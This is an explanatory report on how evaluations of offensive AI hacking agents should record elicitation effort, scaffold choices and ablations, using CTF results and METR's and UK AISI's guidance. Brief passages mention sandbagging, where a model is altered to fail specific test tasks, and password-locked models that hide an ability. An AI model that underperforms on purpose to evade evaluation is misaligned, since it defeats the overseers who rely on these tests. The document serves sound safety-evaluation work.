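# Reporting elicitation effort and scaffold ablations in studies of offensive AI agents

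## Why does an offensive agent's score need a record of the researchers' work?

An offensive AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it attack computer systems over many steps, for example by writing code and running commands against a target machine. AI developers, government institutes and university groups test these agents in closed environments to estimate how much a model could help an attacker. They usually publish a single number, the share of hacking tasks the agent completed. Before measuring it, researchers write the agent's instructions, build its tools and fix its faults. Under several proposals, researchers would record this work and remove parts of the agent one at a time, so that readers can judge how much of the score comes from the model.

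### The parts of a test

The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text, but it cannot run commands by itself. The scaffold, also called a "harness", is the software that sends the model the instructions and history, reads the reply, runs any command in it, returns the output, and repeats until a stopping rule ends the run. The prompt is the text that gives the model its role and task. Tools are programs the model can call through the scaffold, such as a command line or a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into readable code.

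Most tasks in this field are capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, security exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden string called the flag. A script can score them automatically by comparing the submitted string with the correct one. The solve rate is the share of tasks, or of runs, that the agent completes.

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a typical set-up. Nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025 each made ten attempts at each of 71 CTFs, for a total of 6,390 runs. The agent had five tools: Python, a command line, a disassembler, a decompiler and a tool for submitting the flag. A run ended when the agent submitted the correct flag, when the history grew too long for the model to take in, or after 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models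 read and write). If a reply contained no tool call, the scaffold inserted a message urging the model to continue. A task counted as solved if at least one of the ten attempts succeeded.

Researchers chose each of those settings, and a different choice can change the score. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, UK AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A team that stopped at 10 million would have reported a lower score for the same model.

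AISI's agent is close to what evaluators call a plain agent, a model in a minimal scaffold, usually a simple loop with a command line and a short general prompt. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), describes scaffolds ranging from lightweight wrappers around the model to complex systems with many parts. The paper's own scaffold supplied tools, a prompting procedure and error handling, and its controller loop allowed at most 30 interactions per task. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the paper's 50 CTFs, including 4 of the 8 easy ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Most of AISI's transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, so a cap of 30 interactions would have cut many of them short. The two solve rates come from different tasks and models, but even if those were the same,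 the differences in scaffolding would keep the rates from being comparable.

### An invented study, from first run to published score

Elicitation is work done after training to bring out what a model can do. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some techniques: prompting the model to plan, giving it tools, choosing the best of several candidate answers, placing the model in a scaffold, and having several copies of it criticise one another. Elicitation effort is the human time, tuning and computing that a team puts into this work before the reported result.

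The following study and its numbers are invented. Two researchers want to know how well a new model can hack. They tune an agent on a development set of 20 CTFs and hold out another 40 as a test set for the final score.

The two researchers start with a plain agent, which solves 6 of the 20 development tasks (30%). One of them reads the transcripts and notices that several failed attempts ended early with a request for further instructions. She adds to the prompt that nobody will answer and that the model should continue. On the next run, the agent solves 8 tasks. The researchers have now completed one tuning iteration (run the agent, inspect the result, change something) and have a second version of the prompt.

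Real teams do the same, sometimes for a large gain. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2026 paper on defensive security, the researchers kept modifying an agent's prompt until they saw better performance, and the average reward rose by about 35%.

In the invented study, several tasks involve compiled programs, and the model uses up its budget reading machine code. Someone who knows reverse engineering recognises that the agent needs a decompiler. The researchers add one, and the agent solves 11 tasks with the same model.

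Then they find that the target machine crashed during three of the failed tasks. They correct a setting and repeat those runs, and two succeed, which raises the total to 13. The correction is fair, since no agent can break into a machine that is down. But they found the problem only because someone checked, and people check failures more closely than successes. Scoring programs can also be faulty. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents, the score on one task was 29 out of 31 at all five settings of the model's reasoning effort. The identical failures led the researchers to two defects in their own checking code, and after they fixed these, the score was 31 at every setting.

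After 12 tuning iterations and 70 engineer-hours (each is one hour of one person's work), the agent solves 14 of the 20 development tasks. Three prompt versions look about equally good, so the researchers run all three on the 40 held-out tasks. The versions solve 17, 18 and 21 tasks. The paper reports 21, a solve rate of 52.5%.

That last choice can inflate the score. On 40 tasks, a solve rate near one half has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a gap of three or four tasks can easily be luck, and a team that picks the winner after seeing the scores includes that luck in its result. The team also ends up using the test set as a second development set. It then writes in the abstract that the model solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks, and a news headline repeats this with the model's name. Neither includes the 30% at the start, the decompiler, the 70 hours or the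 other two versions.

### The attribution problem

A model and a scaffold together produced the 52.5%, but the headline attributes it to the model alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write *B(M, H)* for the score of model *M* under harness *H*. A typical publication reports *B(M, H\*)* for one undisclosed harness *H\**, and readers take the number as a fact about *M*. According to the same paper, people read such a score in three incompatible ways: as a property of the model when they compare papers, as a measure of the field's progress, and as a property of the whole agent when they decide whether to deploy it. Only the last reading is well defined without further information.

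Their evidence comes from coding benchmarks, where changing only the harness can reverse the ranking of two models. In security, *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) tested 14 models in 80 agent configurations on 15 challenges and found that offensive performance varied greatly with subtle changes to the prompt and the environment. UK AISI states in its trends report that it cannot precisely quantify how much scaffold design and model capability each contribute to its cyber results.

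An extreme case from outside security shows how little of a score may belong to the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. Two frontier models each scored 97.5. A fixed script with no language model in it scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the answer, which left the model almost nothing to decide. The scorer was at fault as well, because it checked the form of the submission and ignored whether the records were correct, and the differences between models appeared only after the researchers had repaired both. From this they derive a condition that any agent test can use:

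*D*<sub>claimed</sub> ⊆ *D*<sub>model</sub>

Here *D*<sub>claimed</sub> is the set of decisions that the researchers claim the test measures, and *D*<sub>model</sub> is the set that the scaffold leaves to the model. If a hacking scaffold uses a fixed rule to select the next step, the solve rate cannot show whether the model would have chosen that step.

One reasonable objection is that attackers use scaffolds too, so perhaps a safety test should measure the model and scaffold together, and separating them is artificial. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this for deployment but reply that anyone who ranks models has to isolate the model's contribution. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise recommends treating variation between scaffolds as part of the system when the system is the object of study, and otherwise testing the same models in several scaffolds and not crediting a model with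 an advantage that appears in only one.

For offensive agents, the objection if anything strengthens the case for a record. Anyone judging the threat from a model and its scaffold together needs to know whether an attacker could build the scaffold. UK AISI points out that malicious actors differ widely in technical ability, expertise and access to computing. A score that took two specialists 70 hours of tuning indicates a different threat from the same score reached by a plain agent on its first run.

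### Two errors that a bare score allows

An offensive agent's score understates what the model can do if researchers put too little effort into elicitation, and readers will credit the model with the researchers' skill if the tuning goes unreported. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns of both overestimates and underestimates. Evaluators may miss capabilities that a model does not display under default settings, or they may overfit the elicitation to particular tasks, so that the gain does not carry over to others. The guidance formally excludes agent tests from its scope but says that its practices apply to many of them.

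UK AISI's transcripts show how a score can underestimate a model's ability. One of the nine models, B4, refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. It kept entering apologies into the tool meant for submitting flags, in runs of about 800 messages. UK AISI concluded that it could not comment on whether B4 could solve tasks it had never attempted. Three other models often replied without calling any tool, and UK AISI thought that small changes to the prompts might have helped. A low score from runs like these may lead a developer or a government to treat a model as harmless until someone with a better prompt shows that it isn't. The underestimate could be large, since UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

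For the opposite error, *Insights Generator* (2026) offers a rare measurement of how much a short spell of human work can add. Professional software engineers had 1.5 hours to improve a scaffold around the model GPT-5.2, guided by an automatically written report on its failures. The mean score on 100 held-out tasks, which were not security tasks, rose from 27.0% to 57.4%. A reader who saw only the second number would credit GPT-5.2 alone with the 30 points gained after the engineers' work. The gain is real because the tasks were held out, but it belongs to the model and scaffold together. A gain from overfitting would shrink on new tasks, as may have happened in the invented study, where the score fell from 70% on the development set to 52.5% on the test set.

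A reader cannot tell from the score alone which error is present. A 30% solve rate could come from a strong model with a careless prompt or a weak model after weeks of help. UK AISI notes that a pass rate by itself does not show whether engineers could get the model to solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would add. The problem is worst in comparisons between models. If a team spends 70 hours on this year's model and runs last year's with a default prompt, the difference between the scores reflects both progress in AI and the team's work.

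### What the proposals ask researchers to record

The proposals differ in scope and detail, but between them they ask for four things:

- Engineer-hours: how much skilled labour did the score cost?
- Tuning iterations: how many chances did the team have to fit the agent to the tasks?
- Prompt versions: which text produced which result, and what did the team try and drop?
- Component ablations: how much does the score change when researchers remove or replace one part of the scaffold?

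Parts of this list already appear in official and academic guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who optimise a test step by step to document each iteration. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, includes person-hours in its sample wording.

In the invented study, the first three records would already exist in the researchers' calendars, run logs and files. For the ablation, the researchers would have to remove the decompiler, leave everything else unchanged, and rerun the agent on the same 40 tasks. If the agent then solved 14 instead of 21, a reader would know that a third of the solved tasks depended on one tool the researchers had thought to add.

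An ablation result applies only to the configuration in which it was measured. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, includes an experiment that varies the reasoning effort of the model GLM-5.1 and holds the other settings fixed. With feedback available to the agent, the pass rate rose from 25.0% at low effort to 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. Without feedback, it fell from 6.7% to 3.3%, then rose to 18.3%. With 60 trials per setting, the drop is only two passes and may be due to chance, but the same increase in effort changed the pass rate by different amounts with and without feedback.

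## How much does the scaffold change the score of the same model?

In published experiments with a fixed model, changing the scaffold changed the score by anywhere from zero to about 80 percentage points. The most extreme results come from outside security, and some comparisons change several things at once, so the size of a gap is hard to interpret without knowing how the experiment was designed.

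### Vulnerability discovery and capture-the-flag tasks

The most direct evidence for security work comes from *SWE-Test*, published in September 2026. Each of its 60 tasks gives the agent the source code of a real program and asks for an input that makes the program take a particular branch. In one mode the agent can also run a checker that reports how close its input has come. The researchers gave each combination of model and scaffold one attempt per task, with a limit of 24 hours and the model's default reasoning effort. Five models ran in more than one scaffold, with these pass rates when the checker was available:

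| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% | not tested |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Terminus 2 is a generic scaffold. Each model's scores in the two scaffolds differ by 14 to 32 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 14-point difference could be partly chance, since its standard error is about 8 points if the runs are independent, but the other four differences are too large for chance to explain. GLM-5.2 scores higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code and lower in Terminus 2, although both of these differences are small enough to be chance.

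Kimi-K2.6 made a median of 242.5 tool calls per run in Terminus 2 and only 68 in Kimi Code, its developer's scaffold, yet it scored higher in Kimi Code. The researchers conclude that a scaffold affects how well an agent turns its actions into solutions, but they warn that two models are too few to show that developers' scaffolds generally beat a neutral one. In their data, Claude Code beat both of the developers' scaffolds. Because they swapped entire scaffolds, identifying which component made the difference would require an ablation.

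Without the checker, GLM-5.1 solved one task in 60 in either scaffold, which is too few to show a difference between scaffolds. GLM-5.2 did better without the checker than GLM-5.1, but its score still depended on the scaffold, at 26.7% in Claude Code and 6.9% in Terminus 2.

GLM-5.1 gained 13 points from higher reasoning effort, as described earlier, less than the 22-point difference between its two scaffolds. The extra effort helped it trigger the branch once it had reached the right function. Runs that reached the function but failed to trigger the branch fell from 32 to 23, while runs that never reached the function stayed about level, at 13 and 14.

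*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that an agent with basic planning, tools and repeated attempts solved 95% of InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking exercises. The result led many people to think that a simple scaffold was enough for hacking tasks. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%, but the teams did not all use the same model, so the increase reflects both newer models and better elicitation and does not measure the effect of the scaffold alone.

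InterCode-CTF has since lost most of its value as a test. *SWE-Test* reports that a 2026 analysis found a solution-leakage rate of about 14% for a frontier model and attributed it to the benchmark's age and likely presence in training data. An agent can recall a memorised answer in almost any scaffold, and when scores are near 100%, a good scaffold can't score much higher than an adequate one.

### A larger token budget

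Some settings take no skill to change, such as the token budget, which is a single number in a configuration file. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, tested how much cyber scores depend on that budget. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns, using models released by the end of November 2025.

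In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends partly on the model. A run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker could easily afford that, but evaluators face a larger expense because they repeat the run over many tasks.

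McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used data from ten models, each with five runs on 71 CTFs. Their method separates the budget from other changes. For each successful run, they recorded κ, the number of tokens the agent had used when it first submitted the correct flag. The solve rate at any budget *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = (number of runs with κ ≤ *t*) / (number of all runs)

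Every point on this curve comes from the same runs, with the same model, prompt and tools, so the rise between 10 and 50 million tokens is due to the budget alone. All ten models were still improving at 50 million, which makes even those scores lower bounds.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts these curves into time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, it was roughly 2 hours with a token budget of 2.5 million, the limit in the transcript study described earlier, and 14 hours with 50 million. The estimated trend in progress across models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

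These scores still depend on human engineering. A model can take in only a limited history at once, so a run of 50 million tokens needs a scaffold with compaction, a feature that replaces older messages with a summary written by the model. McFadyen and colleagues used a standard version of compaction for their main experiment and did not tune it to any benchmark, so they describe their results as a lower bound on what inference scaling can elicit. Their curves show how much additional tokens improve the score once compaction is in place. A team that reports a higher score after weeks of tuning can give the first and last versions of its agent the same budget and attribute any remaining gain to the engineering.

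Larger token budgets add little on some benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues gained only 0.3 percentage points by raising the budget from about 16 million tokens, the upper end of what evaluators usually allow, to 30 million. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points.

HealthBench scores rose by about 14 percentage points when the agent could submit more than one answer. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, which credited the best answer even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. A reader who knows the token budget but not the number of permitted submissions could therefore misjudge the score.

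Even within security, the benefit depends on the kind of work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared the offensive benchmark Cybench with the defensive benchmark BOTS v1, and applied lower spending limits to runs that had already finished. Success on Cybench rose with the budget because agents had more time to explore, run commands and recover from mistakes. On BOTS v1, extra spending and tool use did not meaningfully improve results, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest score at a lower cost than some weaker runs.

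### A controlled comparison on GAIA

Research on general-purpose agents has more carefully planned comparisons than security research does. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models, each in three scaffolds, on 139 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each combination of model and scaffold had three attempts per question, for a planned total of 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished. Reasoning mode was off for every model.

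The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Planner-Actor-Rater splits the work among three roles, one of which reviews progress. In the third scaffold, the model writes a full plan without using tools, then carries it out.

Starace registered four hypotheses before collecting the data:

- At least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more between its best and worst scaffolds on the easier questions, called Level 1. This held, with a gap of 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.
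- Stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. The results contradicted this on the harder Level 2 questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap in the study.
- Planner-Actor-Rater would beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1. This mostly held for the three Anthropic models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5, the Level 2 advantage was small and could be zero.
- Planning first would help with questions that involve files. Only one of ten comparisons supported this, and its support vanished in a robustness check.

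The largest gap between scaffolds is 28 points, for Opus 4.7, which scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. This excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault that affected Anthropic's models, mostly in the two structured scaffolds. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. An analysis limited to questions that every configuration had completed at least once found gaps close to those calculated with the spoiled attempts as failures. The 28-point gap may therefore overstate the scaffold's effect if the fault occurred more often on difficult questions.

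The scaffolds also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop's structure with that of the tools. Across both levels, the two structured scaffolds multiplied Opus's odds of a correct answer by similar amounts, about 3.3 and 3.6, so their shared tools could account for much of Opus's gain.

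A scaffold's structure can affect a model's score even when the tools stay the same. Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% on Level 1 when it had to plan first, clearly below its result in Planner-Actor-Rater with the same tools. By contrast, GPT-5.5's score varied by only 4 points across the three scaffolds on Level 1 and 6 on Level 2. To an evaluator who tested only GPT-5.5, the choice of scaffold would have seemed almost unimportant.

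### The harness gap on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a much larger gap between two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, and its score compares the number of actions an agent uses with a human baseline. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and compact long histories.

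GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Those two runs used different levels of reasoning effort, so the effect of the harness is clearer when the level is the same:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
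| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every effort level, so higher spending does not explain the difference. At maximum effort they cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 in the Standard harness. Reasoning effort also affected scores far less when the model could keep its earlier reasoning. Scores varied by 45 points across effort levels in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter, where nearly every score was close to the ceiling.

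OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra point in the same direction.

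ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares models under one minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter tests a model with the memory features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra still leads by a wide margin on that harness, but the difference in harness added about 37 points to the published gap.

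ARC-AGI-3 contains no hacking tasks, but a long hacking run depends on the same kind of memory, since an agent that loses a password or the record of a failed attempt from its history will have to rediscover it. Finding out how much this would lower the score on a set of CTFs requires a separate measurement.

### Small and null effects

Changing the scaffold sometimes makes no measurable difference. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 using its default scaffolds and the products built for those models, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Neither product outperformed METR's own scaffolds. One of the scaffolds METR describes is a simple ReAct loop.

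This result is compatible with *SWE-Test* if Claude Code's advantage varies with the setting. In *SWE-Test*, Claude Code beat Terminus 2 by up to 32 points, but with different models and tasks, and a large gap can come from a poor Terminus 2 scaffold as easily as from a good Claude Code one. METR's default scaffolds were also not necessarily low-effort. According to Starace, the work for METR's main paper on time horizons included two to three engineer-weeks of scaffold tuning for two of the models.

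On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, the spread in scores between scaffolds appears to have narrowed as models improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists published scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. With Opus 4.5, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code scored 76.8%, less than one point below a much larger system. These results come from different teams, and the Opus range combines two versions, so they cannot show that stronger models need less scaffolding. The Level 2 results on GAIA suggest the opposite.

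A score difference between scaffolds can also be too noisy to interpret. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* changed only the scaffold setting on 15 customer-service tasks, and GPT-4o's average reward fell from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four tasks. The researchers put the noise from running a test only once at 0.133, similar in size to the differences between scaffolds, so they reported the results as estimates without a significance test.

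Two scaffolds can affect a model differently even when its scores are equal. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 took 41% of its answers from the text output of unmodified code and read 3% from a figure. In the CORE-Agent scaffold, the shares were 21% and 31%. For an offensive agent, a similar change could alter which kinds of targets it can attack while barely changing how many tasks it solves.

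### Converting gains into training compute

Ten points on a hard benchmark may represent more progress than 20 on an easy one, so researchers have looked for a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed one, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed five ways to improve a model after its initial training: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating better data for fine-tuning. "Scaffold" as used here covers most of the first four.

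The compute-equivalent gain states how much more training compute a model would have needed to reach the same performance without the improvement. If *P*<sub>0</sub> is performance without it and *P*<sub>1</sub> performance with it, both as functions of training compute *C*, the gain is *C\**/*C*, where *C\** satisfies

*P*<sub>0</sub>(*C\**) = *P*<sub>1</sub>(*C*)

If a tool raises a model's score from 30% to 40%, and a model trained with five times the compute scores 40% without the tool, then the tool has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. The five- to twentyfold figure that UK AISI cites for elicitation is also a compute-equivalent gain.

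The conversion requires a reliable estimate of how scores on that benchmark rise with training compute. The same improvement from the scaffold converts to far more compute where scores rise slowly than where they rise quickly. Davidson and colleagues also note that different enhancements help on different tasks, so a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not imply a gain of 5 on another.

METR (2024) studied post-training enhancements to help evaluators judge how much more dangerous a model could become after testing if its developer keeps improving it, or if someone steals it and builds a better agent around it. METR ran agents based on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a varied set of moderately easy tasks, and estimated how much modest further work could improve their performance. The estimates were meant to inform a safety margin on top of the measured score.

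METR measured, among other things, OpenAI's post-training over time. Post-training changes the model, so two tests of "GPT-4" from different months may not involve the same model. A scaffold comparison holds the model fixed only if the researchers record its exact version.

### Why a gap on one benchmark does not carry over

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* tested how well the order of models survives a change of scaffold. The researchers analysed nine benchmarks with a measure called inter-scaffold reliability. It is close to 1 when two scaffolds rank the same models in the same order on the same tasks, and close to 0 when the ranking in one says almost nothing about the ranking in the other. For a benchmark with *n* tasks,

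ρ = (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>IM</sub>/*n*) / (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>IM</sub>/*n* + σ²<sub>MA</sub> + σ²<sub>e</sub>/*n*)

Here σ²<sub>M</sub> is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds, σ²<sub>IM</sub> is the variation in how models do on particular tasks, σ²<sub>MA</sub> is the variation in how much different models benefit from different scaffolds, and σ²<sub>e</sub> is the remaining variation. A scaffold that improves every model equally does not lower ρ, because the models stay in the same order.

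The estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Adding tasks would not solve this, because the terms divided by *n* disappear as *n* grows but σ²<sub>MA</sub> stays. A larger benchmark would only measure the same few scaffolds more precisely.

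The same analysis suggests a reason for the differences between benchmarks. It found an 84% probability that scaffolds differed more than models in which tasks they helped to solve. A scaffold with a good file reader helps on tasks that involve files, so its effect on the total score depends on how many such tasks the benchmark contains. In hacking, a decompiler could produce a large score gap on a benchmark full of compiled programs and none on a benchmark of web applications.

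None of the nine benchmarks tests offensive security, so even their range may not hold for hacking agents. To measure how much its scaffold contributed, a team has to run the same model in another scaffold on its own tasks, with the same budget and enough repeated runs to distinguish a gap from noise.

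## What do evaluation guidelines and reporting standards ask for?

Several evaluation organisations have published instructions for elicitation, and others have listed what a report should disclose about it. The most detailed documents ask evaluators to log every tuning iteration, describe their prompts or state whether they ran ablations. Engineer-hours appear mainly in sample wording. Most of this guidance is voluntary, and it was written for other kinds of tests, such as question sets or tests of general autonomy, chemistry and biology, so anyone testing a hacking agent has to adapt it.

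### METR's procedure, step by step

In 2024, METR published guidelines for tuning an agent before a test of dangerous capabilities. The score they aim for reflects what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement. Someone may steal the model and fine-tune it, users of a released model may try many clever prompts, and a developer may have altered the model so that it fails the specific tasks in the test. Evaluators can't carry out all possible improvements themselves, so they do a moderate amount of tuning and then judge which of the remaining failures a little more work would have removed. The procedure has five steps:

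1. Do basic elicitation. The team fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, and places it in the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the agent can reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its memory. If the team has several versions, it uses the one that performs best.
2. Tune on a development set. The team finds the most important causes of failure, addresses them and runs the agent again. It may stop once it has dealt with every easily fixable failure and has either addressed all the other major types or addressed the top five causes and seen new types emerge.
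3. Run the agent on a held-out test set and sort the failures into three classes, each with its own treatment.
4. Check for red flags, such as signs of overfitting.
5. Write a report on the results and sign two declarations.

METR calls the three classes of failure spurious, real and tradeoff:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the fix works on almost any set of tasks | A bug cuts off part of the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, repair the run and continue, or count the run as a success |
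| Real | No obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | Easy to fix on these tasks, but the fix may cause problems on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and leave what remains |

In the invented study from the first section, the agent's early stop to ask for further instructions is a spurious failure, because one line in the prompt fixes it on any task. The crashed target machine is also spurious, since METR puts all bugs in that class. The missing decompiler is harder to classify. Poor tooling can be a spurious cause of failure, but METR describes a tradeoff when a tool would help on particular tasks and nobody could build the equivalent for every possible task. It also counts a failure as real if the right tooling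 would take a lot of labour to create or identify. A decompiler is a standard program, but someone who knew reverse engineering had to see that the agent needed one.

Whether the researchers call the problem spurious or real affects the score. If they first noticed it on the test set, calling it spurious would let them add the decompiler and rerun the failed tasks, which would otherwise stay failures.

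METR offers a more concrete test for spurious failures that come from the model's habits. The mistake must be one that an attentive person with no special expertise can spot and correct, and it must recur, mostly in the same direction. Refusals on ethical grounds fall into this category because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. UK AISI's model B4 refused frequently, so evaluators would have needed to do more work before its score was acceptable under METR's procedure. The rules allow evaluators to count each refusal as a success instead, but that would have credited B4 with tasks that nobody had seen it solve. METR acknowledges that the method may overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat some failures as spurious.

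### Checks and declarations

An outside reviewer can use the transcripts to check how the evaluator sorted the runs. Each run counted as a failure needs a summary of what happened and must fit one of the permitted reasons for not fixing it. This check is more likely to catch an evaluator who fixed too little than one who fixed too much.

METR's other rules also limit how evaluators can lower a score. Evaluators may exclude or repeat some runs at their discretion, but they should not use this to lower the total, and a significantly lower score after such changes is evidence of gaming. If a success looks undeserved, they may alter and rerun the task only when the code has a clear bug or a new human baseline shows that the task has become easier. To exclude a task because the model memorised it, they need specific evidence beyond a high score.

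That bias makes sense in a safety test, where missing a dangerous capability is the more serious mistake, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the score is due to the model. To judge that, readers need to know how many successes came from the agent's first attempt and how many from reruns, repairs and reclassified failures.

The red flags include a low success rate on easy tasks, which may indicate poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set, which may indicate overfitting. In the invented study, the drop from 70% to 52.5% is only about 1.4 standard errors and could be chance. METR suggests testing a less heavily tuned agent in such cases. If an early version of the invented agent beat the final one on the held-out tasks, the later tuning would have made the agent worse at those tasks.

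METR recommends that evaluators also test their elicitation procedure on a reference model whose abilities they already know, such as GPT-4. They could also test it on a password-locked model, which is trained to perform badly unless it sees a password. Good elicitation should recover the hidden ability, so locking the model should not change the final score. METR doesn't make this a firm requirement.

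In the first declaration, the researchers state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. In the second, they state that any safety margin they used is large enough to cover what more elicitation, scale or time would add. Under METR's companion protocol, the standard for the first is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. The researchers don't have to rule out every surprise, so the declaration would still have been honest if another team tried 100 strategies and one produced a large gain within a week. METR would ideally have a second team try to beat the score afterwards.

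The first declaration partly serves as a record of effort, but it relies on the researchers' opinion of their own tuning. The procedure doesn't require researchers to report hours or the number of iterations. Its stopping rule depends on which failures remain, so one team could sign the declaration after 10 hours of tuning and another after 300.

According to METR's companion protocol, a small team should be able to complete the whole evaluation in around a month for a few million dollars. The protocol also sets a token budget for each task of at least twice what the human labour would cost. For an eight-hour task at an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the budget would be at least $800. By comparison, the most expensive of AISI's 50-million-token runs cost $60.

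METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three classes of failure behave as it expected. It labelled the whole collection version 0.1 and planned to number later versions, but none appears to have followed. Official guidance from July 2026 still refers readers to the original protocol for agent tests.

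### UK AISI's checklist and the NIST draft

UK AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. Its 2025 protocol is a checklist that its researchers use across cyber, autonomy and other areas. They set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against test data leaking into the tuning. The craft items include fixing egregious failures, giving the model suitable tools and trying all the prompting techniques that might help. UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts as norms that will change with experience.

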